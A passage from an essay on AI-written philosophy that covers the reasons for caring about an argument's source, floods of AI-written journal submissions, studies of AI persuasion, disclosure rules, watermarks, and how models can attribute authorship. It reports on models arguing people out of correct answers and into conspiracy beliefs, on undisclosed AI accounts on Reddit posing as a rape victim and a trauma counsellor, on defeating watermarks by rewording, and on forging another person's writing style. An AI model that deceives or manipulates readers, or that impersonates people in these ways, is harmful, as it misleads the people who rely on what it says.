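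These examples show that an excellent paper is worth publishing whatever its origin. But we know that Bob's paper is excellent only because that is part of the story, whereas real editors have to find out. Suppose Bob sleepwrites a paper every night and one a year is excellent. The journal should still publish that one, but the editors would have to find it among 364 others, and whenever the referees praised a paper, the editors would have to wonder whether the referees had made a mistake. It would be sensible for the editors to consider how Bob writes, even though that doesn't affect the value of his one excellent paper.

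Dan Kaufman thinks a paper's value depends partly on who wrote it. In a passage quoted by Leiter Reports, he says that philosophy is much more like literature than like a hard science, and that it expresses the philosopher's outlook and voice as well as describing its subject. If he is right, Bob's paper would lack something even if every step were sound. This is plausible for an essay on grief, which readers may value partly because somebody lived through it, but much less plausible for a paper on whether Priest's logic stops a contradiction from entailing everything.

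### Evidence about evidence

In July 2026, Eric Schwitzgebel, one of the philosophers behind the Dennett experiment, gave a better reason for caring about the source. Quoted at length in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But readers have limited time and struggle with fine points outside their speciality, so they need some evidence of an argument's quality before they have evaluated it. The fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that its view is worth thinking about. Schwitzgebel calls this evidence about evidence, and thinks a reader would have less of it if a model had written the same words.

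Such evidence still matters after someone has started reading. It affects how often they check details, how readily they absorb the author's phrasing and assumptions, and how hard they try to understand a difficult passage. Meme, a commenter on the Daily Nous post, had given Claude a half-written paper and found some of the reasoning in its response hard to follow. Meme realised that they had nearly always assumed a human author's difficult passages would make sense in the end, but had no such confidence in Claude's. Readers who feel this way will sometimes give up on a passage that is correct. Priest's claim that the truth of not-*A* need not rule out *A* sounds like nonsense at first, and a student who suspected it was machine-made nonsense might never find out what it means.

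Schwitzgebel favours human authors partly because, in his view, human experts think "differently and better" than language models. Another commenter, Matt, doubted both claims. Even if they were true of most philosophy in 2026, they may not stay true, and this reason for favouring human authors would then no longer hold.

A different reason would survive even if models reasoned as well as experts. An expert has chosen her argument over others she could have written, and has usually spent weeks on it, while a chatbot defends whatever view a user requests. (Schwitzgebel also doubts that an expert who merely approves a model's text has given it the same thought.)

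### Whether publication already supplies the evidence

Dale Miller objected that Schwitzgebel's argument works for a random paper on the internet but not for one in a leading journal. Miller argued that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. A commenter called Marketeer made the same point about AI-written papers that pass peer review. Philosophers do rely on journals in this way, usually turning to published work when they want to know which arguments are live (Prindle Institute, 2026).

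How much a reader can infer from a paper's acceptance depends on what proportion of the papers sent to referees were good. Suppose referees accept 80% of good papers and 10% of bad ones. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the true ones for philosophy.

| Share of submissions that are good | Good papers accepted per 1,000 submissions | Bad papers accepted per 1,000 submissions | Chance that an accepted paper is good |
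|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% |

The referees are equally careful in every row. When good papers fall from 10% of submissions to 1%, the chance that an accepted paper is good falls from 47% to about 7%. To get back to 47%, referees would have to accept only about 0.9% of bad papers instead of 10%, without rejecting any more good ones. Alternatively, a journal could require two referees to agree. If they judged independently, they would both accept 64% of good papers and 1% of bad ones, and 39% of accepted papers would be good. But the journal would need twice as many reports and would reject more than a third of the good papers. The improvement would be smaller if the two referees had the same blind spots.

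Miller's reply is therefore sound only while most bad papers never reach referees. If more of them do, journals can lose their value as evidence even if referees are as careful as before.

The table also shows why an author's identity can still matter after publication. The commenter Grumpy Logician replied to Miller that published papers vary greatly, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more than anyone else involved. Suppose half of one philosopher's submissions are good, but only 1% of another source's are. After the same refereeing, an accepted paper has an 89% chance of being good if it came from the philosopher and a 7.5% chance if it came from the other source. Acceptance multiplies the odds by eight in both cases, so a difference between the sources remains.

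Miller then asked why he should prefer a published paper by a human he had never heard of to one by an AI. On these numbers he shouldn't, unless a larger share of unknown humans' submissions are good. If 10% of papers from both are good, acceptance makes them equally trustworthy. If 30% of a model's papers were good, 77% of its accepted ones would be, and a reader with nothing else to go on should prefer the model. Evidence about evidence therefore doesn't always favour humans. But a curious reader can look up what else the unknown human has written and ask her about it, an advantage the calculation leaves out.

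### The flood of submissions

The 1% row would describe philosophy only if many bad papers got past the editors, who reject a lot of submissions before peer review. Editors' accounts from 2026 suggest that so far they catch most of the bad AI papers they notice.

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, writes in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that AI has forced journals to ask who, or what, wrote a manuscript. Daily Nous' *A Scene from the AI Flooding of Academic Journals* quotes his description of at least ten submissions that showed strong evidence of machine-generated content. Little in them made sense, and many of the authors gave false university affiliations. He suspected that somebody was testing whether the journal could detect them.

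Other editors discussed suspected AI submissions in the comments on Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* Kenny Easwaran had suspected AI in about a dozen papers and found only one promising enough to send to a referee. He identified another after the referee had reported on it, and apologised. About half of the AI-written papers seemed to argue that AI can't know things or testify to them. Daniel Greco said that the papers he suspected tended to go on for pages saying very little, so he could recommend rejection without mentioning AI. Both would in principle publish a good AI-written paper.

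Editors may underestimate how much AI-written work they receive, because bad writing is what makes them suspicious. A competent AI paper might reach a referee, and even get published, without anyone noticing. Poor ones can also waste referees' time. An associate professor told Daily Nous about spending twenty minutes with one paper and becoming convinced that AI had written most of it. The editor disagreed, so the professor had to write comments for an author who might not exist.

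The available measurements come from outside philosophy. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* reports that submissions to *Organization Science*, a management journal, have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Real Nous' *Time for Slow Philosophy*, AI-generated papers account for more than the whole increase, so submissions written mainly by people have fallen. In recent months, detection software classed over 40% of submissions as significantly or entirely AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes, but probably not enough to explain a trend that large.

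The journal's editors were rightly stricter with these papers. Papers that the software rated over 70% AI were about a third as likely to receive an invitation to revise and resubmit, but 3.2% still got one. Real Nous calculates that if AI lets someone write more than three times as many papers, their expected number of invitations goes up even though each paper is worse. Authors can therefore have a reason to submit more bad papers even if referees judge nearly every paper correctly.

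Other counts also show rapid growth, though they don't establish its cause. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) found that submissions to journals on one platform grew by 33% in 2026, after 17% the year before. The smallest journals grew by 81% and the largest by 20%. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) reports that editors in applied linguistics and writing studies told colleagues their submissions had doubled or tripled within a year.

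Some overworked referees are also turning to AI. More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* show some use of it, and the journal's editors found those reviews harder to read and act on. If the same model helps to write a paper and to referee it, the referee's approval adds less than calculated, because the model may miss the same mistake both times.

### Cheap arguments and expensive answers

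Until recently, critics had to deal with only as many arguments as people had time to write. Priest needed years to write *In Contradiction*, and logicians could read it faster than he could write another. A chatbot can produce a page on dialetheism in seconds. A logician might need an hour to check whether the page describes the rival theories fairly and another to write a reply, which the chatbot can also answer in seconds.

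This imbalance causes trouble even when the arguments are correct. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts containing 337 results on open problems, all from a model that the public could not yet use. *Those OpenAI Math Results* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that the average result took about three hours of computing, or roughly 1,000 hours in total, which many machines can share. A mathematician who needed one working week to understand each result would take about seven years to finish the batch. Some results might take much longer. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called the writing "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", though she expected to learn a lot from it. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians described the release as "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

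Easwaran heard a similar account from someone working on AI proofs at OpenAI. This person had generated about 1,000 papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of unsolved problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading.

In the Daily Nous discussion, Matthew Braham asked whether philosophers would really ignore an AI that had answered the hard problem of consciousness, the question of why physical processes come with experience. Kris Rhodes pointed out, about a parallel case in mathematics, that readers don't start out knowing that a computer's solution is correct. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof written in a suitable formal language, so they don't have to trust its source, but nobody has a checker for theories of consciousness.

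Patrick Lin concludes that philosophers may reasonably refuse to read or answer anything written with AI, though he doesn't claim that such writing must be wrong. He is concerned that philosophers already have more worthwhile reading than they can manage, and that people with chatbots can overwhelm them with a "Gish gallop", a debating tactic of making weak arguments faster than an opponent can answer them. A rough calculation supports his concern. If one AI post in a hundred deserves a logician's attention, and she needs ten minutes to judge each post, she will spend almost 17 hours on average finding each good one.

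Lin's policy protects experts better than it protects other readers. If every logician ignores the unattended agent's posts about dialetheism, a student will find them uncorrected and could take the silence to mean that nobody has an answer.

The policy could also hurt human dissenters, because readers have to guess who used AI. Eli Alshanetsky worries that if journals insist on human authorship but nobody can verify it, authors will need either a name that editors already trust or a style that referees take to be human. An unknown philosopher with an unpopular thesis and slightly stiff prose could lose a hearing that anonymous review would have given her.

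Large numbers of AI arguments can also make an opinion look better supported than it is. If ten logicians working separately raise the same objection to dialetheism, readers have some reason to think it serious, since ten people are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each logician is twice as likely to raise the objection if the view is flawed. Ten independent objections then multiply the odds that it is flawed by 2^10, or about 1,000. But if one model gives the objection to a million users and they all post it, the odds only double, because there was only one judgement. If the objection comes from different models trained on much the same text, the effect on the odds is somewhere in between. Readers who can evaluate the objection themselves don't need to count how many people make it, but those who can't are likely to go by how common it seems.

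### Whether careful reading is enough

A reader who could reliably tell good reasoning from bad would not need to know who stands behind an argument once they had decided to study it. Experiments on persuasion suggest that many people can't reliably tell the difference, at least in a short conversation with a model.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to philosophy. Psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, each with a correct answer. The questions were so hard that the students did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. On the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, which the student had felt unsure about,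 it argued against whichever answer the student had given.

In one experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation with an AI adviser. When the adviser had argued for the right answer in all four earlier conversations, 95% of students accepted its answer to the fifth question, compared with 61% when it had argued for a wrong answer every time. In a second experiment, students didn't learn the correct answers, and the figures were 90% and 89%, so the adviser's record made almost no difference to its influence.

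In a third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to the last question, which was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Among students who got no feedback, it talked 38% out of the right answer if it had been reliable before and 48% if it had been unreliable, a difference that could be due to chance. Across students with and without feedback, conversations succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 17% for a bare message stating the supposed answer. Much of the effect therefore came from the model's arguments, which are what readers are supposed to judge.

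Knowing something about the subject, or at least having a firm opinion, seems to help people resist bad arguments. In the first two experiments, participants felt sure about the opening question. When the model disagreed with them on it, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. The conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average, so the results are better evidence about quick reading than about a referee's work over several weeks. But a student asking a chatbot about dialetheism is in much the same position as the participants without feedback, and may never learn whether the chatbot was right.

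*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) suggests why models are so convincing. In the study, 19 models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as they could. But the instruction to concentrate on facts also made some models less accurate. Fact-checks rated 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o as accurate when it was told to use information, and 78% when it was given other instructions.

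Models apparently persuade by making many claims, and they get more of them wrong when they make more. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. That doesn't help the reader, since the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less reliable.

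A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. AI still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the experimenters limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

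Participants were also very poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). A page on true contradictions that names eight theories and a dozen papers may likewise impress a newcomer more than a careful page about two theories, whether or not it describes the eight correctly.

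Five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. One conversation probably does little lasting harm. That may not hold for people who talk to a chatbot every day, whom the study didn't test.

Models can also argue people into beliefs that are far more clearly false than dialetheism. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger. The ordinary version was about as effective in both directions.

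Telling the ordinary model to use only accurate claims cut its power to promote conspiracies by roughly two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left it about as good at debunking them. This happened because the people who wrote the model's instructions made it more careful, not because readers became more discerning, which is one reason to care who is responsible for a model even when the whole argument is visible. When a second conversation rebutted the false claims, belief fell below where it had started. A critic might provide that rebuttal for readers of a published paper, but outside critics don't see a private chat.

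Readers may be able to protect themselves a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports experiments in which a short warning gave some protection to participants who read it before talking to a model that was trying to change their minds. A warning can make people more cautious, but it can't identify which of a model's claims are false.

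Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, suggests that people who have to rely on a system they can't fully check should count its answer as one reason among others. They should stop deferring to it when the question is outside the area where it has been tested or when a comparably reliable authority disagrees. Both conditions apply to a chatbot that says the liar sentence is both true and false. A student can still look up the arguments on the page and compare them with what critics of dialetheism have written.

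## What does labelling an argument as AI-made achieve?

A student who asks a chatbot about dialetheism knows where the answer came from, but a referee may not know that a model wrote a paper, and readers of a discussion site may not know that an unattended agent wrote a post. Provenance is information about who or what produced a text, and by what process. It can help such readers decide how much to check. They may also learn from it where to send a complaint, though it doesn't oblige anyone to reply.

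The simplest form of labelling is disclosure, a statement by the author that AI helped. It takes almost no effort to write, and it can cover things no software could detect, such as a long conversation with a model that changed the author's mind. But it depends on the author's honesty, and "AI-assisted" can mean very different things.

Daily Nous' *On the Use of AI in Comments* asks readers of the philosophy news site not to submit AI-written comments, and to identify any AI text they quote or any AI tool they use for translation or light editing. Ray Aldred, who has had aphasia since a stroke, described drafting each paragraph, asking Claude to edit it and explain every change, and rejecting some of them. Another commenter, Matthew Hammerton, imagined someone too lazy to construct an argument, who posts a model's replies until everyone else is exhausted. Both people would have to add a label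 such as "edited with AI", but only Aldred could defend what he had posted. Hammerton thinks the real problem is people who abdicate intellectual responsibility, and readers can't tell from a label who has done that.

### How often authors disclose

Most leading journals now have rules on AI, but few papers disclose using it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70% had a policy, and nearly all of those policies required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published from 2023 onwards. Only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed help from AI.

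The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. He and Bu estimate that AI writing was by then about 40 times as common as disclosure. That ratio is rough because their method estimates the amount of AI text across a large group of papers, can misclassify formulaic human prose as AI-written, and can't distinguish AI-polished grammar from an AI-written argument. They also looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed some elsewhere.

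Even so, the policies seem to have had little effect. AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with policies, which is about what one would expect by chance if 70% of journals have them. Disclosure is becoming more common, but *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) points out that the figures don't establish that policies caused the increase.

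Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found AI disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and in 40% of research papers at EMNLP, a conference on language technology. In its survey, 71% of participants expected a disclosure to include a statement that the authors took responsibility, but only 23% of the ICLR disclosures and 2% of the EMNLP ones included one. The same disclosure appeared in 95 ICLR submissions, and it is very unlikely to have described how all of them were written.

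These authors are still open to criticism if their papers lack a sentence about responsibility, because the papers have their names on them. But their names would let readers hold them to account even if they had disclosed nothing.

### Why authors keep quiet

Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that honest disclosure of AI use harms an author's academic prestige. Reviewers may dismiss a paper as "AI slop" once they know how the author wrote it, however good the argument is. The disclosure also stays with the paper permanently. Authors are therefore most tempted to understate AI's role in the work they expect to build a career on, which is also the work other people are most likely to rely on.

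Authors can do this without lying. They can describe only the final draft, which they revised heavily, and treat the earlier conversations with a model as preparation. They can compare themselves with someone who pastes in whatever a chatbot produces. Or they can write that they "consulted" AI tools and leave the reader to guess what that means. Loi presents these as plausible mechanisms and doesn't measure how common they are.

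Suppose an author loses *s* in reputation by disclosing AI use, and loses *h* if they conceal it and someone finds out, which happens with probability *q*. An author who cares only about reputation will conceal AI use whenever *s* is greater than *qh*. If *h* is ten times as large as *s*, they will conceal it as long as the chance of discovery is below 10%. A journal can change this incentive by making discovery more likely or by reducing the loss of reputation from disclosure.

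Loi proposes to reduce the drawbacks of disclosing AI use through a journal, or a separate track within one, that would at first stand outside the prestige system. It wouldn't apply to be listed in the usual databases, and its papers wouldn't count towards jobs or promotion. Authors would submit a saved record of how they worked, including the models they used, representative prompts and outputs, and an account of how the argument developed.

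Each paper would have two reviewers. One would read only the article and judge it as philosophy. The other would load the author's prompts into a comparable model, follow the documented process and see whether the same key ideas and argumentative structure emerged, even if the wording differed. If a major insight did not appear, the author had probably left something out of the record. Loi estimates that this would take five to nine hours. He wrote his own article with extensive AI help, and its materials include a master prompt of about 20 pages.

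The reproduction test is better at finding gaps in a record than at identifying the author's contribution. A current model told only to defend true contradictions will probably bring up the liar sentence, revenge paradoxes and paraconsistent logic, because people have written about them for decades. A reviewer could therefore reproduce a paper whose author had contributed almost nothing. To rule this out, the reviewer would also need to run the model without the author's detailed prompts and see what was missing.

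In a later text, Loi drops successful reproduction as the standard. He argues that philosophy has no experiment to repeat, since the argument is already on the page, and that the problem with AI is that "it can produce an argument that no agent stands behind". He therefore thinks assessors should ask whether the record shows where human judgement operated, how the work developed, and whether the author understood and endorsed the result. He admits that a model could invent a record with a convincing number of human corrections, but replies that assessors who disagree about what authorship requires will look for different things, so no single fake will satisfy them all. That may work for a while, but a model that can fake one kind of evidence can probably learn to fake several.

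A saved record gives critics more to ask about than any other form of provenance. But it can't make the author answer their questions, and an author who publishes in a journal that doesn't affect careers also has less to lose.

### Marks that don't rely on the author

A watermark is a pattern that the developer builds into a model's text. Before the model chooses each word, software uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary randomly in half, and makes the model slightly favour one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the favoured words. Google marks text from its Gemini models with a related method called SynthID.

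In 200 words of human prose, about 100 should come from the favoured half. A count of 140 is very unlikely to be chance, since fewer than one human text in ten million would score that high. But if someone rewords the page until the pattern survives in only 50 words, the expected count falls to 110, which about one human text in eleven would reach. Watermarks also work poorly where the writer has little choice of words, as in a line-by-line derivation of a contradiction from the liar sentence. And people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can usually switch the watermark off.

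Even an intact watermark identifies only the system that produced the text. A reader who finds a bad argument for dialetheism on a website may learn that it came from Gemini, but not who requested it or decided to publish it.

Signed metadata can identify such a person. It is a record attached to a file that states what produced the file and when. Its digital signature stops matching if anyone alters the contents. The C2PA standard works this way, though companies use it mainly for images and video. Unlike a watermark, the record is lost when somebody copies the text into an email or a web form, so a missing record is not evidence of how the text was produced. A valid signature also proves only who signed, and a publisher can sign a false account of how a book was written.

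An identifier for an agent would work more like a number plate. The agent would attach a code to its messages, and a register would link the code to the person or company operating the agent. Shambaugh could then have contacted the operator of MJ Rathbun without waiting for him to come forward. But operators could give false details or copy another agent's code unless the register checked identities, and they could omit the code unless websites refused unregistered agents. Number plates are useful largely because drivers know that police and courts can act on them. An agent's identifier would likewise need a moderator, a court or some other forum that could act once it had found the operator.

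### Models that recognise the author

These marks all require somebody's cooperation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that current AI models can often identify who or what wrote a text without that cooperation. They gave each model a single text, with no web access, no samples of anyone's writing and no list of candidates. Depending on the experiment, they asked whether a human or an AI had written it, which AI, or which human.

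On the first question, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Desai and colleagues also asked where a text's ideas came from, which matters more for a philosophical argument. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of the prose 94% of the time and the source of the ideas 97% of the time. It did worst on AI prose that expressed human ideas, catching 81% of it, partly because the benchmarks counted even very light AI editing as AI prose.

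An author who conceals AI use is therefore much more likely to be caught now than when most of the papers in He and Bu's study appeared. If *q* rises from 5% to 90%, concealment benefits the author only when disclosure would do almost as much harm as getting caught. Editors would have to run the check, though, and Loi's point about stigma would still apply. Some authors might avoid AI, and others might look for ways to fool the detector.

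On the second question, three of the models named the right developer for about 98% or more of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but they did much worse with texts from other companies. They attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude, possibly because Kimi's developer had trained it on Claude's output. A critic who trusted those attributions would have complained to the wrong company. Fable 5.2 named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, so a critic could seldom say which version had made a mistake.

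The results for human authors are more surprising.

| Texts | How often Fable 5.2 named the author |
|---|---|
| 15,136 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, never made public | 55% |
| Recent reviews for Nature Portfolio journals | 78% |
| 120 recent papers on language technology (any co-author counted) | 46% |
| Recent Reddit comments (username) | 31% |
| Recent comments by Reddit users with over 500 posts in the same forum that year | 69% |

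The model can't have memorised the conference reviews with their authors' names, because nobody had published either. It seems to recognise people from their other writing. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the reviews by people it rated as very familiar, and none by people it rated as completely unfamiliar. On public texts, its answers were right 87% of the time when it gave them at least 25% confidence, so someone trying to unmask an author can ignore its weaker guesses.

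### What dissenters lose

Philosophers who publish under a pseudonym to protect their careers can no longer assume that it will hide them. Desai and colleagues didn't test philosophers, but those with many publications are probably the most exposed. A graduate student who has written little is safer for now, but also has more to lose. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of 91 stories by authors it didn't know. But a short list of suspects makes identification easier. On 2,000 of the conference reviews, Fable 5.2's success rate rose from 55% to 76% when it could choose from 3,672 names. The list of specialists who might have written a pseudonymous paper on sex and gender would be much shorter.

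Mistakes could also hurt people. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers. Such errors are rare, but a philosopher could suffer for an unpopular essay that somebody else wrote, and would have trouble proving they didn't write it. Forgers may be able to cause these errors on purpose. Opus 5.5 imitated Reddit users it knew well and had already identified from real comments. For 45% of those users, it then attributed at least one imitation to the person it had imitated.

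A dissenter can ask a model to disguise their style, but this protects some texts much better than others. For one set of private reviews, it cut the success rate for identifying the author from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's rate fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject and argument still pointed to the author. The disguise also turns human prose into AI prose, which detectors may flag. An editor or reader who follows Patrick Lin's policy of ignoring anything written with AI would then reject a human dissenter's argument because the dissenter had used AI to hide their identity.

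Referees may lose their anonymity too. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, doubts that universities will be content to trust curious authors not to find out who reviewed them. A commenter called Justin was less worried, since philosophers can often guess who wrote a paper already and blind review partly depends on an honour system. But that system is easier to maintain when identifying someone takes some effort. If junior referees expect a powerful author to identify them, they may go easier on a bad paper, which would make peer review less useful to readers.

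Being easier to identify doesn't always make someone more accountable. In Bovens's account, an actor gets to explain itself before the forum passes judgement. But colleagues who identify an anonymous dissenter can quietly reject that person's job application without asking for an explanation.

### Who answered for two hidden authors

For about four months, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The Decoder reports that the 1,783 comments earned 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change their minds. Users didn't notice they were talking to a machine.

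According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), accounts posting AI-generated comments on Reddit posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. A label would have mattered more here than on a page about the liar sentence, because "I am a survivor" is evidence only if the speaker survived, while the liar sentence leads to a contradiction no matter who points it out.

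After the researchers told the forum's moderators that AI had written the comments, it was still unclear who would answer for them. The moderators complained to the university, which said it had formally warned the principal investigator. The university later told Swissinfo (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*) that the lead researcher had left before the study began, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the university as saying that the committee's decisions weren't legally binding.

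The researchers apologised and decided not to publish their results, but they wouldn't reveal their names. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the university said it wouldn't name them either. Reddit banned the accounts and made legal demands. Swissinfo reports that Zurich's data protection commissioner first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers faced some consequences, but the people they had deceived still couldn't connect the experiment with anybody's past or future work.

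The other case involved an invented philosopher. In January 2025 the Italian publisher Tlon released *Hypnocracy*, which argues that power now works by multiplying stories until people can't hold on to any fixed point. The book was credited to Jianwei Xun, supposedly a young thinker from Hong Kong living in Berlin. El Cronista's *El filósofo que inventó un autor bestseller con IA* says that the book was reprinted three times in a month and that Le Figaro interviewed Xun. On 4 April the journalist Sabina Minardi revealed in L'Espresso that Andrea Colamedici, a philosopher and publisher at Tlon, had created Xun using ChatGPT and Claude.

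Colamedici answered under his own name. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (Capra, 2026) reports his explanation that he had planned the deception to demonstrate the book's thesis about unreliable stories and authors. Some critics called it the scam of the year and others a brilliant cultural experiment. Both groups knew whom to praise or blame, and they can remember the episode when they read his next book. Purple Magazine later printed an essay under the invented philosopher's name, *hypnocracy* (Xun, 2025), with a note explaining that Colamedici and language models had created the author.

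The exposure left the book's claims about power as good or bad as before, but it destroyed the evidence that readers had taken from Xun's supposed life and from the interview. The label arrived late in both cases. Colamedici's readers still ended up with someone to question, because he was willing to answer publicly, while the Reddit users had no one.

### What EU law requires

Language Log's *Jianwei Xun* reports that El País withdrew an article about *Hypnocracy* and said that hiding the AI's role had broken European law. That claim was premature in early 2025, because the relevant duties, in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generative systems already on the market until February 2027 to comply with one of these duties, marking their output.

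That duty requires developers to mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin, except when a tool only assists with standard editing. Developers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Organisations and professionals who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that it is artificial. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but this article sets no penalty for poor arguments.

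The publishing duty would not cover many of the arguments discussed here. A defence of true contradictions is probably not a matter of public interest in the Act's sense. The duty also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who lets an agent post on philosophy forums as a hobby may not have to disclose this, although the agent's developer would still have to mark its text.

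Publishers can also avoid the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Tlon might have qualified for that exemption even if the duties had already applied. Readers of such a book might never learn that a model wrote it, but they could complain to the publisher.

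## Can an open record of the reasoning replace an author who answers for it?

A publisher who gets a complaint about such a book still has to work out which claim is wrong and what else depends on it. This would be easier with a logged argument, which is an open, lasting record of an argument's premises, inferences, objections and revisions that anyone can challenge line by line. A log sets out the argument itself, unlike the saved prompts and drafts that Loi asks authors for, which show how somebody produced a text.

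Readers might not need an author if the log is good enough. They could find a weak premise themselves and leave an objection for the next reader. Something close to this has happened in mathematics, with a proof too long for anyone to read.

### An argument in eight lines

Each premise in a log needs a number, so that critics can say which one they reject. The log should state how the premises support the conclusion, because people can accept every premise and still think the conclusion doesn't follow. It should cite sources, so that readers can check whether a borrowed premise comes from where the arguer says it does. Objections and replies should name the line they concern. Revisions need dates, and the old wording has to stay visible, or an arguer could quietly change a premise and make a good objection look foolish.

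A short log for the liar sentence might look like this, with invented dates.

| Line | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March | Premise: Let L be "This sentence is false." L is true exactly when it is false. |
| 2 | 1 March | Premise: L is either true or false. |
| 3 | 1 March | Conclusion: L is both true and false. |
| 4 | 1 March | Support: Lines 1 and 2 entail line 3. Whichever of the two L is, line 1 makes it the other as well. |
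| 5 | 1 March | Source for line 1: the simple account of truth in Priest's *In Contradiction*. |
| 6 | 9 March | Objection to line 2: L might be neither true nor false. |
| 7 | 12 March | Reply to line 6: Accepted for L. But let M be "This sentence is not true." If M is neither true nor false, it is not true, which is what it says. |
| 8 | 12 March | Revision: M replaces L. Line 1 now reads "M is true exactly when it is not true", line 2 "M is either true or not true", and line 3 "M is both true and not true". |

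A critic can no longer answer the argument by saying that M is neither true nor false. Some logicians go further and refuse to accept even "M is either true or not true", and they can see from the log that this is the premise they have to attack.

Another critic might challenge line 1, which relies on the simple account of truth. That account also leads to Curry's paradox, so the critic can attach the paradox to line 1 and ask which step of the paradox the defender rejects, and whether line 4 uses the same step. A defender writing a fluent page about dialetheism could easily avoid these questions.

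The log also keeps corrections. When Ana got a chatbot to correct its account of a rival theory, Ben's conversation was unaffected. If they had both been reading the same log, Ben would have found her objection next to the line she disputed.

Software for this already exists. Mantis, a tool hosted by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, lets users link claims with labels such as "supports" and "refutes", and file challenges and counterexamples. If somebody edits a claim, material filed under the old wording no longer counts towards it. That would stop a source for "L is either true or false" from being counted as support for the new line about M. A person can also accept a claim or dismiss a challenge, with a note giving the reason.

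### Pensatura

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros want AI to build records like this on a far larger scale. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) presents their system, Pensatura, which divides a philosophical question into many AI tasks, such as investigating sources, developing arguments and examining objections, and assembles an overall answer. It keeps the work so that later inquiries can use, challenge and extend it.

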